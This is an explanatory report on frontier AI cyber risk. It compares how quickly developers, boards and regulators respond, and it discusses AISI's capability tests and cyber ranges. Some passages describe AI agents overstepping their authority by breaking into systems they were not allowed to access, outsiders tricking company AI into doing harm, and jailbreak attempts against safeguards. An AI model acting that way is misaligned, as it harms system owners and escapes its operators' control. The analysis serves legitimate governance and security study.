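# Frontier AI risk and the speed of response: AI companies, corporate boards and regulators

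## The claim and the parties it compares

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. They write text and computer code, and when connected to software tools, they can plan and carry out a series of actions with little human direction. A system that does this is called an AI agent. Agents can find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems. As they have become better at this, officials, consultants and academics have argued about which institutions are keeping up with the danger.

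A common claim in that argument ranks three parties by speed:

1. The AI industry moves fastest.
2. Company boards, the directors who oversee a firm's management on behalf of its owners, respond late.
3. Regulators respond later still.

If boards respond to frontier AI risk before regulators do, directors are a company's main protection until the law addresses that risk, and it makes sense to spend money and effort on them. But if some regulators respond first, boards may need to listen to those regulators more than they need another framework of their own.

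### Who makes the claim

The clearest statement of the whole ordering comes from a report that predates today's models, Deloitte's *Rewriting the rules for the digital age* (2017), which is about human resources. It includes a drawing of four curves, in which technology advances exponentially, individuals adapt to it fairly quickly, businesses "move at a slower pace", and public policy adapts "at an even slower pace". Deloitte had job design, minimum wages and trade in mind. The drawing has no curve for boards. Deloitte also gave no measured rate for businesses or governments, so the drawing shows the consulting firm's opinion about the order but isn't evidence for it.

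Among texts from 2026, CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Boards Need to Step Up on AI* comes nearest to the claim. Robert Maciejko and three co-authors, who advise boards, discuss all three parties in one passage. They write that the companies building AI "answer to almost no one", that the boards of other companies lack the tools to govern it, and that the United States has no federal framework for it. They conclude that boards are "the primary line of defense" and that American boards cannot wait for regulators, but they do not say that boards are quicker. Belton Flournoy of the consultancy Protiviti, writing in teiss' *Chaos or control?*, cites a World Economic Forum report on the gap between cyber threats and "organisations' or governments' ability to respond", which does not indicate which of the two responds faster. An undated article, EY's *It’s risk, but not as we know it*, describes boards as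 struggling and regulators as "being left behind too", but does not rank them either.

Most other writers discuss one party at a time. Dan Schulman, chief executive of Verizon, makes a typical comment about the technology in Governance Intelligence's *Are corporate boards ready to govern AI at speed?* (2026): "I've never seen technology change as fast as it is right now". Roger Barker of the Center for Governance says of boards, in Associations Now's *AI, Cybersecurity Top Board Concerns* (2026), that many companies are "changing faster than the governance models that oversee them". Wun, writing for the US directors' association, names this complaint in *Governance Lag* (2026). *AI adoption outpaces governance, legal leaders warn* (Sugue, 2026) reports a survey in which nearly 60% of about 200 senior legal executives said that AI adoption was outrunning governance in their own organisations.

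Complaints about public authorities are older. Technology tends to change faster than the law and institutions that govern it, which scholars call the pacing problem. A participant quoted in ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) said that "technology moves very fast, and the world of governance is moving much slower". Centre for Future Generations' *The closing window for AI governance* contrasts regulatory processes that take years with technologies that change in months. Stanford's AI Index for 2026, quoted in IAPP's *A view from DC*, describes the frameworks for governing AI as "falling behind", without separating company frameworks from public ones.

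None of these texts from 2025 and 2026 ranks all three parties, though others may. Readers have to infer the ordering from separate complaints, each of which compares one institution with the technology. Even if boards and regulators are both slower than AI, we can't tell from that which of the two is slower.

Many of the people who say that boards are behind also sell boards advice or training. In Cambridge Judge Business School's *Securing the Future* (2026), Professor Matthew Grimes argues that AI changes faster than anyone can update a framework. The same publication promotes the school's own course for directors. But a regulator that sells neither has made a similar complaint. APRA (2026), which supervises Australian banks, insurers and pension funds, examined a group of large firms and found that many boards were "still developing the technical literacy" they needed to challenge management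 on AI risk.

### The parties

"Industry", "boards" and "regulators" each cover several groups that work at different speeds.

The industry that moves fastest is AI development, meaning companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic that build frontier models. Far more companies only use those models, and many of them are slow. IMD's *When AI evolves quarterly, but your organization plans annually* (2026), by the management professor Michael Yaziji, describes a large company whose procurement team spent three months getting an AI tool approved. By the time the tool was in place, two newer versions had superseded it. Its marketing department had meanwhile been using ChatGPT for six months despite a ban. By Yaziji's own estimate, AI technology has a cycle of three to nine months and corporate planning has one of three to five years. His comparison does not include regulators.

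People also judge the parties on different kinds of speed. They call developers fast for releasing more capable models quickly, and boards or regulators slow for taking a long time to respond to risks. A developer can release models quickly and still be slow to respond to risks.

The same division applies to boards. An AI developer's directors can learn of a new capability their company has created before the public does, if management tells them, whereas directors of a bank or a retailer generally learn of it afterwards. Anthropic's board, for example, had at least the opportunity to know in advance about Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking ability that the company announced in April 2026 but held back from public release. The complaints about boards quoted above concern companies that use AI or face attacks carried out with it, so they are poor evidence about the boards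 of OpenAI or Anthropic.

Public authorities vary most of all:

- Legislators make new law, which takes long. The Centre for Future Generations counts more than three years for the EU's AI Act.
- Supervisors examine and direct firms that they already regulate, under powers they already hold. APRA examined large firms' use of AI in late 2025 and wrote to every firm it supervises in April 2026, with no new statute.
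- Security agencies, such as Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, track threats and advise on defence. They can publish within days but mostly cannot punish anyone.

People who say that regulators come last are usually thinking of legislators. But in June 2026 the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the UK, the US, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, told companies to hurry. Computer Weekly's *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes* quotes their statement that "the timeline is not years, it is months."

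### How a board works

A board appoints the chief executive to run the company and can dismiss them. It also approves strategy and large spending, and decides how much risk the company may take. Most directors of a large listed company are usually non-executive, meaning they take no part in running it day to day, and they often have other jobs. Board committees do the detailed work, typically with one for audit and often another for risk.

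Writers on this subject usually describe boards as meeting quarterly. *The Leadership Lag*, a web essay, contrasts that schedule with AI systems that change weekly and warns that "value leaks between the meetings". Boards also have other business to cover when they meet. In a survey that appeared in *Governance of AI* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2025), 17% of respondents said their boards took up AI at every meeting, and 31% said it was not on the agenda at all. A board can call an emergency meeting, but only if someone alerts it to the problem.

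That somebody is normally an executive. Directors depend on management for nearly everything they know about the company. The security chief (the executive responsible for information security) reports on the state of its computer systems. Maciejko and his co-authors describe a type of board that leaves AI to the chief technology officer and receives "a sanitized two-page update once a quarter". APRA found a related weakness in Australia, where boards relied too heavily on presentations and summaries from AI vendors. More meetings alone would not fix this. Heckart, a contributor to Corporate Board Member's *Boards Must Build AI Governance Now*, argues that directors lack "the right questions to ask" and struggle to understand the answers.

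The law sets a low minimum for boards. In Delaware, the legal home of many large US companies, the duty of oversight requires directors to make sure a system exists for reporting serious risks to them, to monitor that system and to respond to warning signs. Under the test quoted in Akin Gump's *Does AI Care About Caremark?*, a court will hold them liable only for "a sustained or systematic failure", so a board can lag for a long time without breaking the law.

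### Two forms of agentic cyber threat

An agentic cyber threat is harm to computer systems done by AI agents. It takes two forms, and they put different people under suspicion.

In one form, an attacker directs the agent. *Board Governance Brief*, a web compilation for directors, cites Anthropic's disclosure in November 2025 that Chinese attackers had used its Claude model to help carry out widespread cyberattacks. The victim's board has to ask whether the company's defences can cope with a faster attacker.

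In the other form, nobody intends an attack, but a company's own agent exceeds its authority, and the board has to ask what its company has set running. For example, a company might give an agent a test exercise, and the agent might break into a stranger's server to find the answer. *The key bottleneck for effective AI governance*, a forum post, notes that newer models from both Anthropic and OpenAI have in fact accessed systems they were not supposed to. Collins (2026) reported in *UK cyber defenses ‘likely’ to be breached, warns AI minister* that by October 2026 Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, wanted more done about unauthorised activity by agents.

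The boundary is not always clear. In the Harvard Gazette's *Time for government, business leaders to figure out AI cybersecurity regulation*, Harvard computer scientist James Mickens describes an outsider who sends commands to AI running inside a company's data centre and tricks it into doing harm. The AI belongs to the company but the attacker directs it, so the case counts as an attack. Australia's two financial regulators, APRA and the companies and markets regulator ASIC, named both forms in *Resilience at Frontier AI Speed* (2026), listing faster and more sophisticated cyber threats alongside "unintended actions and outcomes" from autonomous systems.

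### Guidance, binding rules and the ladder of responses

Guidance is an official statement of what firms should do that creates no new legal duty. A binding rule is a law or regulation whose breach an authority can punish. Computer Weekly's *UK businesses must face up to AI threat, says government* describes an April 2026 open letter to business leaders in which the British minister Liz Kendall urged boards to discuss cyber risk regularly and consider signing up to a Cyber Governance Code of Practice. The code was guidance, so companies could ignore it without breaking the law. Kendall also mentioned the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would create binding rules but was not yet law.

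Supervisors blur the line between guidance and binding rules. APRA described its April letter as guidance but told firms it would pursue enforcement "where appropriate" if they failed to manage AI risks. It could make that threat because its risk management standards are already binding and apply to any technology. In the letter, APRA added no new duties but explained how it would interpret the existing ones.

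Since "responding" can mean anything from reading a newspaper to surviving an attack, it helps to break it into steps.

| Party | Step | When the party has reached it |
|---|---|---|
| Board | Awareness | Directors have heard of the risk |
| Board | Knowledge | They understand what it could do to their own company |
| Board | Decision | They have approved money, set limits or made a named person responsible |
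| Board | Tested readiness | The company has rehearsed an incident and recovered in the time it had allowed |
| Public authority | Warning | Officials have described the risk in public |
| Public authority | Guidance | Officials have set out what firms should do |
| Public authority | Binding rule | A law or regulation is in force and applies to the firms concerned |
| Public authority | Enforcement | An authority has acted against a firm for a breach |

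Officials draw much the same distinctions for boards. In August 2026, APRA and ASIC wrote that "the question is no longer whether entities understand frontier AI risk", as quoted in Mondaq's *APRA and ASIC's coordinated approach to frontier AI*. They now wanted to know whether firms could make decisions, keep critical operations going and recover. The Five Eyes agencies told boards that "it is not enough to have controls", according to Professional Security's *Five Eyes on AI*, because leaders must be confident that the controls will work in a real incident. Nora Denzel, a director at several technology companies, calls it "vibe governance" when a company has a policy and has bought a tool but no one can show that either works.

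The steps of the ladder don't have to be taken in order. A board may buy a product before it understands the risk, and a supervisor may enforce an old rule without issuing new guidance. The fastest response is also not always the best. The Blavatnik School of Government's *The 30-Day problem* defends slow democratic procedure, arguing that it often reveals risks a rushed process misses, and cites the EU's long deliberation over the AI Act as its example.

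The response lag for any one of these steps is the time between a change in the risk and that step, so a single firm has several lags. For example, at an invented insurer, Calder Mutual, the security chief telephones the chair two days after a developer announces a model that can break into corporate networks. Six weeks later, an outside specialist explains to the directors what such an attack would do to the claims system. In the third month, the directors approve a budget to install urgent security updates within three days instead of the previous thirty. Calder first rehearses an attack in the eleventh month, and restoring the claims system takes nine days against a target of two. It passes a second rehearsal in the fifteenth month.

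Calder's response lag is two days if measured by awareness, three months by decisions, and fifteen months by tested readiness. Suppose a security agency issues a public warning eight days after the announcement and the legislature passes a binding rule in the third year. The board is years ahead if its awareness is compared with the new law, but more than a year behind if its tested readiness is compared with the agency's warning.

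Real companies show a similar split. *AI governance becomes a board mandate as operational reality lags* (Estrada, 2025) reports a survey by the claims-management firm Sedgwick in which 70% of the Fortune 500 executives who responded said their companies had AI risk committees. Setting up a committee is a fairly early decision, and it doesn't show whether the company could restore its systems after an attack.

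## Theories of why oversight falls behind technology

Two scholarly explanations for slow oversight long predate frontier AI and recur in today's complaints. The pacing problem is that technology develops faster than oversight of it. The Collingridge dilemma is that by the time people know enough about a technology to control it, they may no longer be able to. Both ideas come from work on law and public policy, so applying them to company boards takes some extra reasoning.

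### The pacing problem

Larry Downes, who writes on technology and law, gave the pacing problem its best-known wording: "Technology changes exponentially, but social, economic, and legal systems change incrementally." *Even Chinese Communists Understand the Fundamental Law of Disruption* (2011) quotes this line on Technology Liberation Front, a blog that opposes technology regulation.

Exponential growth doubles a quantity at regular intervals, while incremental growth adds about the same amount each time. Suppose a technology's power doubles every year and the law improves by one unit a year, both starting at one. After three years the technology is at 8 and the law at 4, and after ten years they are at 1,024 and 11. If the legislature had worked twice as fast, the law would be at 21 after ten years. If Downes is right, telling institutions to hurry won't close the gap for long.

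Downes (2008) explains in *Dog Bites Man* that law changes slowly by design. Judges apply old precedents to new facts, and legislatures deliberate to restrain passion and overreaction. He thinks this works well when society changes gradually but fails when a technology breaks with what came before. One of his examples is eBay's liability for counterfeit goods, on which American and French courts reached opposite conclusions from nearly identical facts. That example shows courts disagreeing about how to apply old law, which is a different problem from having no law ready.

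The law professor Gary Marchant thinks that legal institutions are also slowing down. His chapter *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law*, in *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, 2011), describes legislation as often gridlocked, court proceedings as slow and regulation as "ossified". By this he means that agencies find it ever harder to make or change rules. As a result, some problems fall under outdated rules and others under none. He gives the example of American air pollution law. Congress tied the duties of polluted areas to a particular ozone standard, although the same statute required the Environmental Protection Agency to update that standard periodically. Once the agency did so, the duties no longer made sense.

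Marchant also cites experts in many fields who believe that the law is behind technology. We can't tell from their opinions how often old laws have worked well for new technology, because people comment little when they do.

The abstract of a talk by Downes, in *The Laws of Disruption*, describes social, political and economic systems, like law, as changing more slowly than technology. Companies are economic systems, so his principle applies to their boards as well as to regulators. It does not rank these slower systems by speed.

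### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, described what he called the dilemma of control in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He wrote that early in a technology's life "not enough can be known about its harmful social consequences", and that once these are apparent, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

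Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, rebuilds the argument from two conditions. To avoid a technology's harm, people must know about it and must still be able to change the technology. Usually they meet only one condition at a time:

1. While the technology is young, its makers can change it easily, but nobody knows which changes to make.
2. As it spreads, its effects become visible.
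3. Other technologies come to depend on it, so changing it means changing them as well. Collingridge called this entrenchment.
4. By the time the case for control is clear, control is expensive and slow.

David Collingridge's example was the car. In 1908 engineers could easily have redesigned it, but nobody could foresee the air pollution. By the time everyone could see the pollution, the car was very hard to change.

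Entrenchment involves people as well as machines. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a UCLA Law Review article, points to the groups that form around a technology and have an interest in keeping it. The benefits of a technology also tend to be immediate and private, while the harms are delayed and shared. When a board approves an AI agent, its company gets the savings, but if the agent breaks into someone else's server, an outsider bears part of the cost.

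Demos Helsinki's *What is the Collingridge dilemma* notes that a technology's consequences may at first be known only to those closely involved in developing it. With frontier AI, those people are the developer's staff, so a developer's board can hear of a danger before a regulator or a bank's board does.

Collingridge probably overstated how little people can know about a technology at an early stage. As Croy points out, people could forecast the effects of an electric car in 1990 far better than those of a car in 1908, because knowledge builds up gradually. *Social Control of Technological Risks* adds that a new technology often does harm in a familiar way. A new factory process may be hard to understand, but regulators know what its smoke will do. Most of the big successes in managing environmental and safety risks over forty years involved familiar harms like this, where regulation came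 late but caught up. Nuclear power and aviation are different because their worst accidents are rare and hard to predict. Their safety has depended on layers of backup and a limited number of competent operators.

The two forms of agentic cyber threat differ in how familiar they are. An attacker's agent gets in through weak passwords and outdated software, much as human attackers do, and security staff have known about these weaknesses for decades. A company's own agent exceeding its authority is a less familiar problem. Early ignorance is therefore a better excuse for responding slowly to runaway agents than to AI-assisted attacks.

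### What slows regulators

A regulator must learn about a risk before it can write a rule to address it. The firm holds the test results and incident logs, and the regulator sees what the firm must report or chooses to share. Understanding this material takes expertise, and Coglianese, who studies regulation, argues that regulators need skilled people most of all.

The authority also needs jurisdiction. A banking supervisor can question a bank about the AI it buys but may have no power over the developer, which may also be in another country. Making rules also takes time. An American agency normally has to publish a proposal, consider public comments and prepare to defend the rule in court. Enforcement can take years more. When a US appeals court ruled in 2001 on what Microsoft had done six years earlier, it said that six years "seems like an eternity in the computer industry".

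Companies that expect to lose from a rule have good reason to lobby against it at every stage. In his introduction to the volume by Marchant and colleagues, Andrew Askland notes the worry that agencies are open to capture, meaning they come to serve the firms they regulate. Collingridge's dilemma makes this worse, because an industry usually has more money and allies by the time its harms are clear.

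Legislators also have limited attention, and often only a disaster gets them to act on an issue. A 2018 post on Technology Liberation Front uses Jonathan Rauch's term "demosclerosis" for the way old programmes accumulate until a government can hardly adapt. Rauch was describing the US federal government, and other governments may adapt more easily.

Nearly all of these obstacles hinder binding rules. A security agency still needs information to publish a warning, but it doesn't need a comment period or a new statute.

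### What slows boards

A board can approve a budget in an afternoon. Its delays mostly come before the question reaches the table.

A board that meets every 13 weeks and receives its papers two weeks ahead will discuss a new threat between 2 and 15 weeks after it emerges, or after about 8.5 weeks on average if the timing is random. If the directors then ask for a proposal and vote on it at the next meeting, the vote comes an average of 21.5 weeks after the threat emerges. An emergency meeting would remove most of that delay.

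The executive who would have to warn the board about a problem is sometimes responsible for the work in question. For example, a manager who deployed an AI agent may be slow to tell directors that it has entered systems without permission. Even when directors receive an honest report, they also have accounts, pay, acquisitions and strategy to discuss, and can easily postpone dealing with a risk that has not yet harmed the company.

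Board membership also changes slowly. If one of ten directors leaves each year and the board always picks a security expert as the replacement, it will take three years to get three experts. The board can add seats or hire advisers sooner, but its existing members first have to realise they need help.

Regulators, like boards, depend on a company's managers for information. A regulator may have legal power to demand documents, and directors can dismiss a chief executive who withholds them, but both must first know enough to ask for the documents.

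### Whether the law really lags

Some legal scholars reject the complaint that law lags behind technology. Lyria Bennett Moses, in *Adapting the Law to Technological Change* (2003), observes that people who make it seldom define what keeping up would mean. All conduct is already subject to law, whatever tools people use. A killer who uses a newly invented device has still committed murder, and most inventions require no change in the law.

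In a later article, Bennett Moses (2007), in *Recurring Dilemmas*, criticises the image of a race, because it treats law and technology as things with a measurable stage of progress. Her point counts against the arithmetic of the pacing problem: nobody has a unit in which the law scores 11 and technology 1,024. She replaces the race with four distinct problems that new technology can cause. AI agents could cause all of them:

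- **A need for special law.** Legislators may want developers to report dangerous incidents, a duty that older law may not contain.
- **Uncertainty.** Hacking offences usually require a person who acted knowingly. If an agent breaks in without instructions, it may be unclear who committed the offence.
- **Rules that cover too much or too little.** A rule that staff must pass background checks before they use a sensitive system does not cover an agent with the same access.
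- **Obsolescence.** A 30-day deadline for installing security updates rests on the premise that attackers need weeks to exploit a flaw.

*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that general-purpose law, including the law on compensation for harm, can already handle new technologies, and that legislators should not try to keep pace with them. Jones (2017), in *Does Technology Drive Law?*, criticizes the practice of asking whether each new technology is so exceptional that it uproots existing law.

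The economist David Friedman (2001) points out in *Does Technology Require New Law?* that technology can change the cost of breaking and enforcing a rule. If AI agents make hacking much cheaper, the legal definition of the offence stays the same, but the number of offences grows beyond what the police can handle. General law also tends to act after the harm, through the courts, and it gives a security chief little guidance on how quickly to install an update.

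Bennett Moses is right about the law on the books. If an applicable rule counts as a response, then public authorities responded to AI-assisted hacking before it existed. Her objection is weaker against complaints that guidance or enforcement is slow.

### The case for waiting

Regulating a technology late may also be sensible. *Regulation of Inchoate Technologies* (2010) argues that lawmakers should regulate immature technologies "differently and probably less". Forecasts are poor while a technology is young, and an early rule can lock in a mistake. *Law Proofing the Future* adds that early laws invite biased enforcement and capture by industry. In *Runaway Technology*, Fairfield describes a view of law in which judges and lawyers often wait years for a technology to mature, because a rule made too soon would be a mistake.

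A simple inequality captures the choice. Let *p* be the chance that a rule written today is wrong, and *C* the cost of living with a wrong rule until someone corrects it. Let *h* be the harm per year that the rule would prevent and that nobody can undo later, and *t* the number of years of waiting. If waiting leads to a correct rule, it is worthwhile only when

*p* × *C* > *h* × *t*

With invented values of 0.5 for *p*, 40 for *C* and 5 for *h*, waiting is worthwhile for up to four years, when the total harm reaches *pC*, or 20. If the yearly harm starts at 5 and doubles each year, the total is 15 after two years and 35 after three, so waiting stops being worthwhile during the third year. Delay is a poor policy when a danger grows quickly and its damage is permanent.

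*Social Control of Technological Risks* qualifies its own success stories in a similar way, noting that controls can lag and then catch up only if nature does not suddenly collapse first. Cyberattacks vary in whether their damage can be undone. A company with working backups can restore an encrypted database, but nobody can recall stolen medical records from the internet or revive a patient who died while a hospital's systems were down.

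Askland gives another reason not to wait until a technology nears the market. Officials who follow it from the start learn about it more easily and may influence its design before other systems lock it in. They don't need to pass a law to do this, so a government that studies a technology early can still wait to regulate it.

### Remedies

According to Croy, Collingridge thought early prediction hopeless and recommended decisions that people can correct quickly and cheaply. Genus and Stirling add that he advised keeping several technical options open. A company that follows this advice might retain a second AI supplier and a manual way to process claims. This flexibility costs money, and Croy objects that nobody can tell how much of it to buy in the early days, when it would be most useful. Another 2018 post on Technology Liberation Front instead treats the Collingridge dilemma as an implicit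 call for pre-emptive control of young technologies.

Most proposed remedies put rules in place sooner or make wrong rules easier to correct. One is to give an authority standing powers and flexible standards. Legislators require firms to manage their serious risks, and the authority interprets that duty as technology changes. The authority can then act without a new statute, which is how APRA could write to Australian firms about AI. However, firms are less certain what the duty requires, and the authority needs staff who understand the technology.

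A sunset clause, or expiry date, helps correct old mistakes because the rule lapses unless legislators review and renew it. However, a gridlocked legislature may let a good rule lapse.

Liability gives a company a reason to take care before any regulator has written a detailed rule, because the company may have to compensate the people it harms. Courts can also raise the standard of reasonable care as better safeguards become common. This incentive weakens when victims cannot prove who caused the damage, or when the damage exceeds what the company can pay.

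Insurers put a price on the risk. They can require certain controls before they sell cover, and can revise their terms at each renewal, often yearly. But they need data on past losses, and there is little for a new threat. One AI-driven attack could also hit thousands of their customers at once, and insurers that fear this may exclude such attacks from their policies.

Legislators can also tie duties to measured capability. They might require safeguards before release for any model that can break into a test network without help. The duty then begins when a model reaches that level, however long that takes. The test may be unreliable, though, because developers may run it themselves and it may underestimate what an attacker could get the model to do.

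### What the theories predict

Each explanation leads to expectations that evidence could contradict.

| Explanation | Expected order | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Downes's pacing problem | Technology comes first. Boards and public authorities both trail, in no stated order | Response lags shrink as AI improves faster |
| Marchant's slowing legal institutions | Warnings and guidance come well before new binding rules | New statutes arrive about as soon as guidance |
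| Collingridge's dilemma | Developers' staff know first, and their boards may be next. Other boards and regulators learn later | Outsiders find the dangers before developers do |
| Bennett Moses's objection | Some binding rules apply from the first day, before any board has acted | Courts find that old rules do not reach the conduct |
| Delays inside boards | Boards decide soon after management alerts them, but the alert may come late | Boards that hear early still take years to decide |

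None of these theories implies that boards generally act before regulators. The best argument that they do is that a board needs fewer people's consent than a legislature, so it should approve spending on defences before a new law takes effect. By the same reasoning, a security agency should issue a warning before most boards decide. Companies should have tested defences later still, because they have to buy them, install them and rehearse.

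Comparing the speed of boards and regulators is also difficult because a supervisor can send a letter to every firm it oversees on the same date, while thousands of boards respond on different dates. The quickest boards will probably act before any regulator, and the slowest may act only when a supervisor makes them. A fair test would compare the typical board with the authority that oversees its company, using the same kind of response for both.

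## How fast the cyber threat has grown, and how soon incidents came to light

A response lag starts when the risk changes, so measuring it requires a date for that change. For AI agents, this could be when they became able to do a certain kind of damage or when somebody learned that they had done it. Government tests show roughly when agents gained the ability, and published accounts show when somebody learned of the damage, but only for incidents that someone noticed and chose to disclose.

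### The length of task a model can finish

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests the most capable models, often before their release. One thing it estimates is a model's cyber time horizon, the length of hacking task the model can finish without help at a chosen rate of success. The length is the time a human expert would need. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains the method:

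1. AISI collects self-contained tasks in which a model must find and exploit a weakness in a target system.
2. It gives each task a duration. For over a third of them it timed human experts, and for the rest it relies on experts' estimates.
3. It runs each model on the tasks with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. Tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes.
4. From the success rates, it calculates the task length at which the model would succeed 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, the answer was 16 minutes.
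5. It fits an exponential curve to the best models at each date and reads off how long the time horizon takes to double.

In November 2025 AISI estimated the doubling time at 8 months. In February 2026 it lowered the estimate to 4.7 months, counting from late 2024, when developers introduced models that reason through a problem before answering. Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did much better than either estimate implied. AISI doesn't know whether their results are part of a new, faster trend or a one-off jump.

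The estimate nearly halved in three months, so it is not stable. AISI did check whether the February figure depended on a single model, and found that it stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months whichever one was left out. It also compared its results with those of METR, a research non-profit that runs similar tests on general software work. AISI calculated that METR's data give a doubling time of 4.2 months, or 4 with Mythos Preview included. The two organisations used different tasks and got similar answers, which is better evidence than either result alone.

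The test is also running out of tasks that are difficult for the models. Only six tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 did the same on five, and on the sixth once AISI lifted the token limit. When a model completes every task, the test can't measure how much more it could do. AISI keeps the limit partly because, without it, models succeed too often for AISI to calculate a time horizon. The limit makes models look weaker than they are, while the small number of long tasks could bias the result in either direction.

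### What a delay costs

If capability doubles every *D* months and an institution takes *T* months to respond, capability grows during the delay by a factor of

2^(*T*/*D*)

A *D* of 4 is close to the recent estimates. A *D* of 7 is more cautious and nearer to AISI's November 2025 estimate.

| Delay | Growth if *D* = 4 | Growth if *D* = 7 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months, between quarterly board meetings | 1.7 times | 1.3 times |
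| 5 months, roughly the average wait for a vote at a board that meets quarterly and asks for a proposal first | 2.4 times | 1.6 times |
| 12 months, between annual reports | 8 times | 3.3 times |
| 15 months, the invented insurer Calder Mutual's wait for tested readiness | 13 times | 4.4 times |

A board that hears about AI threats every three months has a fairly recent picture whichever doubling time is right, because the choice makes little difference over a single quarter. The uncertainty matters a great deal for a board that relies on an annual assessment, which may be planning for attackers with a third or an eighth of their present ability, depending on the doubling time.

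The same formula applies to public authorities. The EU needed at least three years for its AI Act, and in three years capability would grow by a factor of about 35 at *D* = 7 and 512 at *D* = 4. The larger number deserves little confidence, because AISI describes its curve as an imperfect model, not a forecast, and small errors in *D* lead to enormous errors in the result over several years. The formula is useful for delays of months.

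### Simulated attacks on whole networks

To test whether a model can carry out an entire attack, which short tasks don't show, AISI builds simulated company networks called cyber ranges. Its range "The Last Ones" has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely. AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete them.

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model was the first to finish the range, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. It also solved 73% of AISI's expert-level hacking exercises. No model could complete any of these exercises before April 2025.

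By May AISI had tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for GPT-5.5. With so few attempts, luck could explain much of the difference. The newer version also completed a second range, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts, which is harder to put down to luck because no model had finished that range before. The newer version had no launch or new name, so a board or supervisor that reviews the threat only when a developer announces a model would have missed the change.

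Nobody was defending either range, and models were not penalised for setting off alarms, so AISI built harder ranges. On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported results from Zero Energy, the hardest so far. This range imitates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. It has automated defences, and its designers did not deliberately include a route for attackers to find. To succeed, a model had to gain administrator control over the research part of the network.

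Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solved the simulation in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it was able to finish. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The "just over five hours" in The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) was the time of the fastest run.

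AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the range, and models solved it the first time AISI used it. At a doubling time of four months, capability grows 2.4 times while such a range is being built, so the people who measure AI have a response lag too. The Romanian news site cursdeguvernare.ro, in *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”*, reports AISI's admission that progress in 2026 outran its forecasts, although it kept raising them during the year.

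AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling". That is fair as a description of what the models can do with such a network, since a larger budget, better tools or a human guide could all have helped them. As a description of real attacks it would be misleading, because several conditions favoured the models:

- AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally make them refuse such work.
- No security staff were watching the network.
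- One of Windows's own protections was off for technical reasons, and the systems lacked recent security updates.
- A setup error gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than AISI had intended.

A range that a model either solves or fails can also make progress look more sudden than it is. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests models for security risks, compares that model with GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed every attempt at Zero Energy. On challenges at several levels of difficulty, the success rate rose from 14% for Sol to 63% for Astra on easy ones, from 15% to 30% on medium ones and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved any in the top tier. These gains are large, but well short of a jump from failing every attempt to solving every one. Sol's success rate also rose slightly from easy to hard challenges, so the levels may not match what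 models find difficult.

OpenAI had publicly warned of this ability more than three months before AISI published its result. The company's highest level of cyber danger, Critical, covers a model that can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a broad goal. In August OpenAI said it could not rule out that its forthcoming Astra model had reached that level.

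### Why a longer task is not a larger risk in the same proportion

We should not expect eight times the damage just because models can finish tasks eight times as long. An attack does harm only if somebody attempts it, it gets past the defences, and the victim cannot quickly repair the result. Time horizons are mostly relevant to whether an attack gets past the defences, and AISI measures them mostly on targets that nobody is actively defending.

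Safeguards reduce what an ordinary customer can get a model to do. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra with requests designed to trick it into helping with forbidden hacking, and reports that it refused 91.5% of them, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But an attacker can try again, so the refusal rate may overstate how safe the model is against a persistent one. If each attempt independently had an 8.5% chance of success, ten attempts would succeed at least once 59% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI also monitors accounts it considers risky, so the true chance could be much lower.

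The risk could grow faster than task length if attacks also become cheaper. The median cost of solving Zero Energy was 61% lower with GPT-6.2 Astra than with GPT-6 Astra. With no safeguards in the way, $10,000 would pay for 59 runs of the newer model at the median cost, compared with 23 of the older one. An attack that is too expensive to try on a small company may become worthwhile when the price falls.

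In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre cautions that the Zero Energy results do not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team. He adds that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. The test's lack of a security team is therefore little comfort to a company with weak defences, which may not have one either.

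Task-length figures describe only the attackers' side, and defenders are getting better AI tools too. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, suffered an intrusion by AI agents in July 2026. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that the company detected and analysed the attack largely with its own AI.

### Attacks in the world

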